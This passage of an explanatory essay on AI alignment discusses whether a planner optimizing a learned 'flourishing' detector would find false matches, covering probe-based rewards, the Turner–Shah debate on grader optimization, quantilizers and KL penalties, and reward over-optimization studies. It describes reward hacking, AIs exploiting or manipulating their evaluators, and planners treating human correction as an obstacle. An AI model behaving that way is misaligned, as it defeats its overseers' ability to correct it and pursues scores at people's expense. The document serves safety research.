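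Gumbsch and colleagues also describe WorldGym, a system that comes closer to Byrnes's planning cycle. A learned video model generates video of what would happen if a robot followed a policy, and a frozen vision-language model evaluates the video. A policy could get a good evaluation because the video model predicted the wrong outcome or because the vision-language model misjudged the video. Only a trial with a real robot would expose the prediction error, and finding the evaluation error would also require someone to check whether the robot had done what people wanted.

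### A language model's own features as the reward

In all these robot experiments, the judge worked from pictures, whereas the detector in Byrnes's proposal reads internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of such a detector in *Features as Rewards*. They used a language model's features, the internal activity that represents concepts, to reward a copy of the same model for making fewer false claims.

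Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, write long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them using web search. The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks that take a model's internal activity as input, to reproduce these judgements. One probe finds the claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.

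When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, then writes a suitable response. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by one score for readability and another for staying on topic. A language model provides those two scores because a probe trained to recognize a good correction is not trained to judge the text's other qualities. Because the scores are multiplied, unreadable text gets a low reward even if the probe gives it a high score.

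The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the one with the best score. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. When the corrections were left out of the answer, the reduction was 31%, about the same as the original model achieved with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but without reinforcement learning.

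The AI would not have become this much more accurate if it had mainly learned to write text that fooled the probes. False matches therefore did not dominate the result, though some could have occurred despite the average improvement. Choosing the best of 32 responses is also a much smaller search than choosing among the 100 plans in the earlier worked example, where false matches almost never won. The probes were well calibrated on ordinary text, so a score of 0.8 meant roughly an 80% chance of being right. But the highest of 32 scores will tend to be somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse.

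During training, the probes read the activity of the frozen original model as it processed the new text. The model being trained could therefore earn reward only by changing what it wrote, not by disguising its own activity. As in Byrnes's design, a search could still find cases that the detector overrates.

Another recent method reads a model's internal activity without rewarding the model for it. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a small probe predicts how often a model will solve a problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with this prediction. A program that checks the answer determines the reward, and the prediction for each attempt comes from the model's activity during a different attempt. The model therefore gains nothing by raising the probe's prediction. The method indicates that internal activity contains useful information about the model's chance of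 success, but it does not test what happens when an AI maximizes a probe's output.

### Whether well-behaved language models are evidence

Language models often follow instructions sensibly. A coding assistant asked to make sure a program has no memory leaks will not normally delete all the code, even though an empty file has no leaks. If AIs already avoid such solutions, edge instantiation might seem like a problem of older systems.

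Byrnes disputes this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and by "ruthless sociopath" he means an AI that would lie, cheat or steal whenever this served its goals and would not care whether people lived or died. He argues that impressive achievements need an explanation, since random actions would almost never produce them. In practice, he sees only two explanations, which are that the AI learned to imitate people who can do such things or that it searches for actions that would achieve its goals.

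Byrnes argues that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. They predict what a person would write and then write it, and since most people are not ruthless, the models mostly aren't either. Reinforcement learning and planning instead search for any action that raises the score, and Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". They turn the idea that it is good for a person to be happy into the goal of making that person's happiness as probable as possible.

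Put in terms of false matches, his claim is that imitation keeps an AI's behaviour close to the base distribution, where detectors are reliable, while a planner has no such limit. If so, the good behaviour of language models is weak evidence about how planners will behave, like the 50 small trials in the worked example.

Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning produces many useful systems because programmers correct their agents. When an agent does something they didn't want, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race. The programmers could see this and change the reward. Published results therefore come mostly from agents that people have corrected. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI plans well enough to treat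 correction as an obstacle.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so Byrnes should be less certain that models' abilities come mostly from imitation. Byrnes had cited several 2025 papers that played down reinforcement learning's contribution, but the commenter doubted that such evidence would stay relevant for long. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, also from 2026, came about because the interviewer was surprised that the coding assistant Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. It discusses the idea that later training adds only a "thin layer" of goal-directed search. This idea becomes harder to defend as later training adds more of that search.

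Experiments on language models suggest that reinforcement learning can, but does not always, amplify false matches. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines training in which a program checks each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. In theory, if training penalizes departures from the original model, two answers to the same question that earn equal reward should keep their original relative odds. For example, if the model was 20 times as likely to give the right answer as a wrong one that the program accepts, that ratio should not change. In practice, all questions share one set of weights, and many training methods use little or no penalty. In the experiments, exploitation was greater when the same shortcut worked more widely, but this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. Whether exploitation rose or fell overall depended on the size of the training steps.

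These checkers are programs rather than concept detectors, but something similar could plausibly happen in a brain-like AI. Its Thought Generator would also use shared connections for many kinds of thought, so a feature that raised the flourishing score in many situations, such as simulating the people involved, could spread from one plan to others.

Another objection is that future AIs will pursue goals but need not be ruthless about it. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* compared them to good scientists and entrepreneurs, who pursue ambitious goals without doing anything very dangerous. The commenter thought that training a language model to have a good character, and continuing that training as it learned, was more than 50% likely to produce such AIs, but was less confident about superintelligence. Another argument in the same discussion is that people often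 pursue a subgoal because it serves their values, and they notice when succeeding at it has damaged something they care about. This limits how far they pursue the subgoal, and it might do the same for an AI.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, mathematics and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep choosing which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks this requires some objective to prevent errors from accumulating. As the models updated their weights with more of their own discoveries, the original human text would influence them less, and the objective would come to determine their behaviour.

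The commenters asked why a model couldn't imitate the human process of discovery, including the social instincts that guide it. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person both before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but does not learn the general process by which the person changed. He expects a new kind of AI to have that ability. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts a change of method larger than the one that led to today's language models.

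Byrnes's argument depends heavily on that judgement about the limits of imitation, which he based on the models of early 2026. If AIs built from language models continue to discover things far beyond their training data while remaining considerate, that will be strong evidence that an AI can search for new solutions and still behave decently. Even so, the objection is most reassuring about AIs that begin by learning from human behaviour. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to work without that kind of imitation. If he is right, its planner would not start with a human sense of which solutions are acceptable.

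## Whether an agent that values a concept would exploit its own detector

People also plan with concepts learned from examples, and those concepts surely have faults. Yet a parent who loves their children seldom seeks out the situation that would most strongly activate the concept "my children are happy". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of essays in late 2022 that AIs could be similar. In his view, the worst errors come from making an AI aim for high evaluations, and an AI that valued the thing itself would mostly avoid them. If he is right, an AI that valued human flourishing would have little reason to seek out false matches.

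### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner objects to a design he calls grader optimization. An actor proposes plans, a grader gives each plan a number, and the actor's main or only aim is to find the plan with the highest number:

p* = argmax Grader(p)

Here argmax means the plan p at which the grader's output is largest. The grader can be a function in the actor's own mind, such as a prediction of how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan, rather than a device the actor could break, so the objection isn't about reward tampering. Suppose engineers want diamonds and build an actor that wants high grades for its diamond-making plans. Any plan that makes the grader overestimate the number of diamonds then gives the actor what it wants.

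The first essay, which Turner wrote with Garrett Baker, explains this with a parable about a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. This "evaluation-child" chooses the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest. In the other version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. This "value-child" drops a plan if he foresees that it would stop him working.

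Both boys study at first. As evaluation-child comes to understand his mother better, he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher. His model of her mistakenly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he studies less and spends more time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he works out how she judges plans and finds that drawing a strange series of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head cocked at 63 degrees, makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child could become just as intelligent without ever looking for the scribbles, because he values hard work and drawing them isn't hard work.

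Turner doesn't think better graders would solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He also thought it wasteful to build a system in which one part tries to trick another. His follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, describes robust grading as unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

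He allows one exception, a grader that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified way of sitting in a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. This grader is safe to maximize because no unintended plan can score 1. But people who can specify the plan they want that exactly have little need for a planner. A detector for human flourishing is useful because it can score plans that nobody has thought of, and it may score those plans incorrectly.

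### Values that do not need to be perfect

Turner's alternative rests on shard theory, an account of motivation he developed with Quintin Pope. In this theory, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, called a shard, that becomes active in certain situations. A person's candy shard might contain a few thousand rules, such as reaching for candy when they see it and salivating when they are hungry and hear the word "candy". The person would still like candy without the second rule. Turner calls such influences "nonrobust", meaning that they can be incomplete or wrong in some situations and still lead to sensible decisions overall.

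People can also plan around a fault in their own motivation. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at one holiday home with his wife. If he knows this while he is somewhere else, he can avoid the house and try to change.

None of this makes a shard safe to maximize, as Turner concedes for a case very close to the flourishing AI. He imagines an AI with a human-like concept of diamonds and a diamond shard that fires more strongly the more diamonds it expects a plan to produce. If a planner ranked every possible plan by how strongly this shard fired, the top-ranked plan would be an adversarial input to the diamond concept. It would produce objects that activated the concept extremely strongly, but it might produce few real diamonds. Similarly, he expects that a search for whatever most strongly activated a person's candy shard would probably find an adversarial input,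 even though the person really does like candy.

Turner claims that real agents don't search like this. He says that he rarely considers more than three plans at a time, and that most of the choosing happens when his habits of thought determine which three come to mind. He describes value-child arriving at school to find his friends talking about Fortnite. The boy predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths class, and because he values hard work, he looks for a way out. He asks one of them about a homework problem and walks off, without ever trying to find the plan he would rate highest.

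### Reflection as a defence

An agent can also choose what to think about. Turner argues that an intelligent agent will use this ability to protect itself from its own errors, because doing so helps it get what it values.

Suppose an AI values diamonds and could spend the afternoon either improving its manufacturing process or imagining, in full detail, a manipulative superintelligence that would persuade it to adopt a useless plan. If it finished imagining the superintelligence, it would be fooled and would rate the plan extremely highly. But before it starts, it can predict that being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. It therefore gives considering the plan a low score, even though it would give the plan itself a very high one, and works on manufacturing instead.

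Vivek Hebbar, another AI safety researcher, put a similar idea more formally in the discussion. Eval is the agent's rough way of judging plans, and U is the ideal that Eval is meant to approximate. The agent uses Eval to judge the strategy "search very widely and do whatever Eval rates highest". It can infer that such a search would tend to find plans with a high Eval and a low U, so it rejects the strategy.

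Turner liked the comment but denied that people have anything like U. He thinks they have only shards, and that they use those same shards to decide whether to trust their own judgement. This makes the defence harder to apply to a detector, because an agent needs some evidence or standard besides the detector's score to conclude that the detector overrates a plan.

Reflection can also fail through ignorance. The commenter tailcalled suggested that value-child might read popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but replied that he would not be looking for mistakes. An agent should encounter far fewer errors by accident than it would by searching for them.

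Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, doubted that this was enough. People fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies fairly often, including some they invent themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as that society does, and could meet dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner accepted that such ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but pointed out that many of these cases involve one person trying to deceive another.

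### What selected the few plans

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, made the most persistent objections. He did not think an agent was safe merely because it considered only two or three plans. Those plans are presumably not random, so something must have selected them. If that process favoured a slightly wrong goal, all of them could be bad.

Shah also asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get a boy who valued challenging work, so he took harder and harder courses and got worse and worse grades. An engineer training an AI to want diamonds could make a similar mistake by rewarding it for a photograph of diamonds, or for thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks. That AI might later cover the universe with quartz. Deleting one rule from a shard is harmless, as Turner said, but a shard that points at the wrong thing is dangerous because it guides everything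 the agent does.

These examples concern training an AI to want the wrong thing, which the flourishing scenario assumes engineers have avoided. Another of Shah's examples applies even if they have. An AI that values diamonds finds a way to make them with less energy, but the process leaves a few impurities. Across many factories, even a 0.001% energy saving is large, so the AI has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. The AI is now searching along the boundary of its own concept, though it doesn't mean to deceive itself. A defender of Turner's view replied that the AI would be cautious here to avoid changing its values by accident. Shah thought that an agent seeking high evaluations could be equally cautious about changes to its evaluator.

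Some commenters doubted that engineers could do without an explicit search. A comment on *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* argues that an AI must plan with its world model when it has no existing behaviour to copy and cannot practise enough by trial and error. It then has no true reward signal while it plans, so it has to optimize against a learned reward function. Byrnes expects powerful brain-like AI to work in roughly these conditions, at least when it attempts something new.

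### Who decides what counts as an error

Byrnes took part in the discussion in 2022, a few months before he published his proposal about flourishing. He thought Turner's arguments counted against simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of plans, but didn't show that an AI could do without a grader. For example, a grader might compare each plan with a billion learned patterns and take a weighted average. Deleting a few of those patterns would matter as little as deleting one rule from the candy shard.

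Byrnes's main reply was that the AI pursues its own concept of a diamond, which may differ from the programmer's. Where the two differ, the programmer sees an AI exploiting an edge case, while the AI sees "an awesome out-of-the-box way to make lots of diamonds". Byrnes argued that Turner's account seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer.

A reflective AI avoids inputs that it regards as adversarial, but it uses its own concepts to decide which inputs those are. If it considers an endless game of The Sims an especially good form of human flourishing, it will see no error to avoid. This is a serious problem for Turner's defence.

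Turner later said that his writing had been unclear. In December 2022 he added a note to the first essay explaining that not every use of a grader is grader optimization. He gave the example of thinking of five ways to spend the day with his brother and choosing the one that sounds most fun. That choice would be grader optimization only if his sole goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

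### The search for a definition

Shah wanted a definition that would separate the two kinds of agent. He was surprised by a short program that Turner had written to show how an agent with values might plan, because it looked like an ordinary optimizer. The program works as follows:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing.
2. Have the world model suggest five changes to the plan.
3. Predict the consequences of each change, and let the diamond shard score them.
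4. Accept the first change that raises the score, and return to step 2.
5. Carry out the plan when no suggested change improves it.

Shah asked why this agent was not optimizing its grader's output. He said a good definition of such optimization should cover the systems that Turner criticized, such as AIs that seek human approval, but exclude Turner's program. It should also imply a high risk of disaster that the program does not share. Turner offered several definitions but admitted that none was sufficient.

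His clearest attempt to distinguish the two agents depends on what each uses its world model to predict. An agent that values diamonds predicts how many diamonds a plan would lead to, while a grader optimizer predicts what number its diamond grader would output. Shah replied that both agents choose plans by the output of a learned predictor, and that either predictor might or might not detect a trick. The grader optimizer could even do well if its grader gave low scores to plans for deceiving it.

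Turner then argued that the suggestions in step 2 depend on what the agent was rewarded for in training. An agent rewarded for making diamonds will have learned to think of ideas about mining and synthesis, while one rewarded for high grades will have learned tricks that work on the grader, and might well suggest studying the grader's code. Shah accepted this but said that it shifted the argument to training history, which Turner had mostly left out of his comparison of motives.

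They also disagreed about whether repeated small improvements amount to maximization. Turner compared his program to gradient descent, which lowers a network's error step by step, and said this is very different from picking one of the networks with the lowest possible error. Shah thought picking such a network was a decent first approximation of gradient descent. Turner answered that gradient descent doesn't reliably find the lowest possible error, because training a small network to copy a larger one can reduce the small network's error further. Shah replied that he didn't really disagree but didn't see why it mattered. He still thought it unclear which kind of agent would be safer. He expected both to fail if their flaws were large enough, one by manipulating its grader and the other by fighting people for resources to serve its inhuman values.

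### Which child the flourishing AI resembles

In a comment on the second essay, Byrnes separated two claims that he thought Turner had conflated. The first is that the AI's algorithm does whatever its evaluator scores highly. In people, he suggested, the evaluator's output is roughly valence, so the claim is close to the truism that people do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the AI's world model includes its own evaluator, and the AI wants that evaluator to output a high score. This describes a hedonist, who thinks about how to have pleasant thoughts and does whatever will lead to them. Turner replied that he found nothing in the comment to disagree with, and that he had never meant to rule out the first kind of agent.

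The AI in Byrnes's proposal is of the first kind. It uses the detector's output to choose between, for example, a town with a clinic and a town with better roads. A plan to tamper with the detector should score badly, just as a plan for self-deception would. The AI's planning cycle is also nearly the same as Turner's program, with a flourishing detector in place of the diamond shard. The AI therefore resembles value-child in what it wants.

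This rules out one route to a false match, because the AI would have no motive to study its detector for the equivalent of scribbles on a blackboard. But Turner's concession about the diamond shard applies directly to this AI, since it scores a plan by how strongly a concept fires. The AI also fits the wording of his definition of a grader optimizer, because its detector's output is the only quantity its planner raises. So even with a good motive, whether the AI ends up with a false match depends on how it searches.

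The AI might not stay like value-child, either. Byrnes noted obvious reasons why a powerful reinforcement learner of the first kind might turn into the second, though he didn't think this inevitable. The detector's output rewards the brain-like AI, so any thought that raises the output becomes more likely to return. If the AI ever found that thinking about its detector produced high valence, it could learn to want the detector's activation for its own sake.

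### Breadth, proposals and self-knowledge

A narrow search offers protection, since an AI that made only small improvements to ordinary plans might never imagine anything like the Sims future. In one comment, Byrnes expected disaster mainly from graders with three features: people specify them directly instead of letting them grow more complex as the range of plans widens, they look only at a plan's consequences, and they must judge wildly unusual plans. The flourishing AI is at risk on all three counts. Its engineers freeze the detector after one round of training on videos of people's lives, and they want a powerful planner because it will have ideas that people have not had.

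A narrow search might also widen. One commenter on Turner's third essay imagined that value-child's school closes in a pandemic and he goes to live on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. His habits of hard work depended on classrooms and timetables, so most of them no longer help. To keep working, he would have to recognize hard work as his goal and plan for it. The commenter thought that all highly capable agents would come to treat their values as explicit goals, which would bring back maximization. People do sometimes reason like this, and some have followed a moral theory to an extreme as a result, but most never reduce their values to a single goal.

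The way the AI proposes plans could help at first. While it deals only with familiar situations, its detector mostly agrees with people's judgement, so it is rewarded for ideas such as clinics and roads and learns to propose more of them. Turner's point about the history of training favours the AI only until a false match is first rewarded, because the AI will then think of similar plans more often.

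Reflection protects the AI from some errors much better than others, as two plans with invented scores show. The first plan is to consult a manipulative program that would convince the AI of an absurd scheme. If the AI listened, it would score the scheme at 0.99. Before listening, however, it foresees that the scheme would lead to a ruined town, which scores 0.10, so it doesn't listen. Reflection works here because the AI judges the false belief by its true consequences. The second plan is to spend a month searching through unusual futures. The AI foresees that this search would lead it to the modified game of The Sims, which scores 0.72, while its usual way of thinking would lead to a real town, which scores 0.70, so it prefers the search. Reflection doesn't catch this error because the AI has forecast the consequences correctly, and the detector scores them as wrongly in reflection as it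 does in planning.

The AI's world model would probably include the fact that people reject the game, but that fact affects the AI's choice only if it changes the detector's output. Protests might change the output, because people protesting in the training videos were usually unhappy, but nobody is left to protest in a future where the game has replaced everyone.

Even if exchanging a town for a computer game somehow appealed to the concept of flourishing held by a person in the same position, it would conflict with their loyalty to friends, their sense of shame and probably their ordinary caution. Values that fail in different cases can compensate for one another's errors. Byrnes's simplest design removes this protection by setting every valence except that of flourishing to zero. Turner's comparison with people is therefore least convincing for this design, although this design needs it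 most.

In the second essay, Turner called his points "deeply important". When he later reread it, he was still excited by it, but as a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think, one that sometimes applied to people and might eventually apply to language models trained to act as agents. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about planners, and by February 2026 he was arguing that the search for high-scoring actions itself tends to make an AI ruthless. If the search is the main danger, engineers could try to change the rule the AI uses to choose among the plans it has scored.

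## Soft maxima: preferring high scores without taking the highest

A soft maximum is a rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. The engineers would keep the detector and change only the last step of planning, so the AI picks a plan at random, with better odds for plans that score well. Any such rule needs a base distribution of plans treated as ordinary, such as those people would produce. If false matches are rare among ordinary plans, an AI that stays fairly close to the base distribution should seldom choose one.

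### Three rules

Let p(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution and f(x) its score. Exponential weighting multiplies each plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

p_β(x) = p(x)·exp(f(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x)·exp(f(x)/β) over all plans, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature β sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. A very large β leaves the base distribution p almost unchanged, and a β close to zero amounts to ordinary maximization.

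Developers of language models aim at this same distribution when they train a model on human feedback. They reward high scores but penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, and they usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/p(x))

Here π is the new distribution. The divergence is zero when π equals p, and its unit is the nat. The developers want the π that maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence. Putting p_β into the definition gives, for every π,

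E_π[f] − β·KL(π‖p) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every π, and the second is never positive, so the best choice is π = p_β.

Calculating Z would require scoring every possible plan or, for a language model, every possible text. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this is infeasible in practice. Best-of-n sampling is a substitute that takes much less computation. It draws n plans from the base distribution and picks the one with the highest score.

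Jessica Taylor proposed the third rule, the quantilizer, in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. If T is that top fraction, the probability of choosing plan x is

Q(x) = p(x)/q if x is in T, and 0 otherwise

An AI could approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 1,000 ordinary plans and picking one of the best ten at random.

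The appeal of the quantilizer is a guarantee that takes one line to prove. Let A be any class of plans. The quantilizer can choose a member of A only if that member is also in T, so

Q(A) = p(A ∩ T)/q ≤ p(A)/q

A q-quantilizer makes no class of plans more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If people would produce a certain kind of plan once in 10,000 times, a 1% quantilizer produces it at most once in 100. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are bad or how badly the detector misjudges them. The same argument covers any harm that can be measured as a non-negative number. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer does, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as relying on the base distribution. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best rule with this limit on harm.

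Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since n draws include a member of A with probability at most n·p(A). For both best-of-100 sampling and a 1% quantilizer, the probability of selecting a member of A is therefore at most 100·p(A).

### The rules applied to the worked example

In the earlier worked example, one plan in 10,000 is a false match, with a true value of 0 and a score that can be enormous. The 1% quantilizer's cut-off falls at a score of about 3.3. Ordinary plans above it have an average true value of 1.885. A little under half of the false matches also clear the cut-off, so false matches make up about 0.46% of the quantilizer's choices.

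Exponential weighting does much worse. With these normal distributions, it multiplies the total probability of ordinary plans by exp(1/β²) and the total probability of false matches by exp(450/β²), before dividing by Z. At β = 1, the factors are about 2.7 and e⁴⁵⁰, so practically every choice is a false match. At β = 10, they are 1.01 and 90, and only 0.9% of choices are false matches, but the rule barely distinguishes good ordinary plans from bad ones.

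| Rule | Share of false matches | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | almost 100% | 0.00 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 10 | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| Best of 100 | 0.5% | 1.77 |
| 1% quantilizer | 0.5% | 1.88 |
| 0.1% quantilizer | 4% | 2.28 |
| 0.01% quantilizer | 43% | 1.65 |

No choice of β raises the average true value above about 0.11, because exponential weighting depends on the size of a score, while the quantilizer depends only on its rank. The quantilizer gives a false match in the top 1% the same weight whether it scores 75 or 4. At β = 1, exponential weighting favors a score of 75 over a score of 4 by a factor of e⁷¹. A β large enough to make that factor moderate also gives scores of 4 and 0 nearly equal weight.

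The conclusion for β = 1 holds even without plans that score around 900, which the formula depends on but no realistic collection would contain. Among a million plans, the best false match scores about 75 and gets a weight of e⁷⁵, while all the ordinary plans together have a total weight of about e¹⁵.

An easy repair is to replace each score with its percentile rank, which makes the rule usable in the worked example. Khalaf and colleagues assume in their analysis that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they regard this as a minor assumption because anyone can make that replacement. With β = 0.01, exponential weighting of the ranks can't make any plan more than about 100 times as likely, and its results are nearly the same as those of taking the best of 100.

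Byrnes's detector might also have a limited output. If f always lies between 0 and 1, exponential weighting raises a plan's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25. But discrimination between plans is weak at that temperature, since a plan that scores 0.70 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 0.60.

The last two rows of the table show that the quantilizer's guarantee gets weaker as q shrinks. At q = 0.01%, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

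### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty on KL divergence can fail completely as a substitute for a quantilizer, even though it also keeps the AI near ordinary behaviour. If scores under the base distribution have a heavy tail, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base distribution arbitrarily close to zero.

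To build one, choose a huge score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, because the AI now gets more than t with probability c/t. The divergence is about

(c/t)·log[(c/t) / P(f > t)]

When f has a heavy tail, P(f > t) falls so slowly that the magnitude of its logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the expression shrinks towards zero as t increases.

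Suppose that P(f > t) = 1/t³ for every t above 1, so that the average score is 1.5. If t is a million and c is 10, the probability of a score above a million rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the average score rises to about 16.5. The divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024.

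Kwa and colleagues also proved that when true value has a light tail, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. The AI's average score can therefore rise enormously with no gain in true value, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. Such an AI would behave normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and carry out a plan with an extremely high score the other time. That might be tolerable for an AI that answers questions, but if an AI could make an irreversible change to the world, that one time could matter more than all the others.

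The theorem proves that these distributions exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. When developers subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the score, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of keeping the divergence near a fixed target. An AI that already gets a huge score from rare exploits can then make those exploits more severe only by using them less often or by giving worse ordinary answers, and giving worse ordinary answers lowers its score much less.

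When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can keep raising true value, just as stronger selection can.

The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. A language model that wrote the best text from their search 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. So this theorem probably doesn't explain the over-optimization researchers have measured in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on true value, as they do in the worked example.

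### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence is lenient with rare events because it counts only the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. The chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖p) = Σ π(x)²/p(x) − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cost 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits every class of plans, though less tightly than a quantilizer does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

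π(A) ≤ p(A) + √(χ²·p(A))

If false matches make up one in 10,000 draws from the base distribution, and the AI's chi-squared divergence from that distribution is at most 9, false matches can make up at most about 3% of its choices. A limit on KL divergence gives much poorer protection. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and keeps false matches to at most 1% of choices. Another distribution with the same KL divergence could produce false matches 57% of the time.

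An AI that maximizes its average score minus (β/2)·χ² weights each plan by p(x)·max(0, f(x) − c), where c depends on β. Above c, this weight grows linearly with the score f(x) instead of exponentially. With c = 1.5 in the worked example, about 1.1% of choices are false matches and the average true value is about 1.36. Exponential weighting with a similar share of false matches gave an average true value of 0.10.

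*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies this idea to language models. It presents a method that trains a model directly on people's comparisons of answers, with a chi-squared penalty, and tests it on summarization against direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that uses KL. The paper also shows that when no single score can represent people's preferences, no method can guarantee good results from data that cover only one good way of behaving.

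### Over-optimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI in 2022, was the first careful measurement of how the gap between score and true value grows in practice. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a small model and scored those answers with the gold model.

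The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not a temperature. For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at about 150 samples and loses all its gain at about 24 million. Gao et al. chose the first formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

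"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary noise would only slow the rise. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before the decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty acted much like stopping the training early. Gao and his co-authors cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor scale for comparing methods.

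*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Khalaf and colleagues proved in 2025 that for best-of-n and similar rules, true value switches between rising and falling at most once as search strength increases. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this result to look for the best strength from a sample of answers with known scores and true values. It works well for common errors but would miss false matches too rare to appear in the sample.

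*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and eventually falls as the number of samples grows. A pessimistic correction, which marks down uncertain estimates, kept accuracy rising.

The newest measurements concern how much search a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true value over the base distribution:

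gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2rM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, σ is the standard deviation of true value, and r is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. More search increases the gain up to a certain point. After that, only more data can increase it, and very slowly because of the logarithm.

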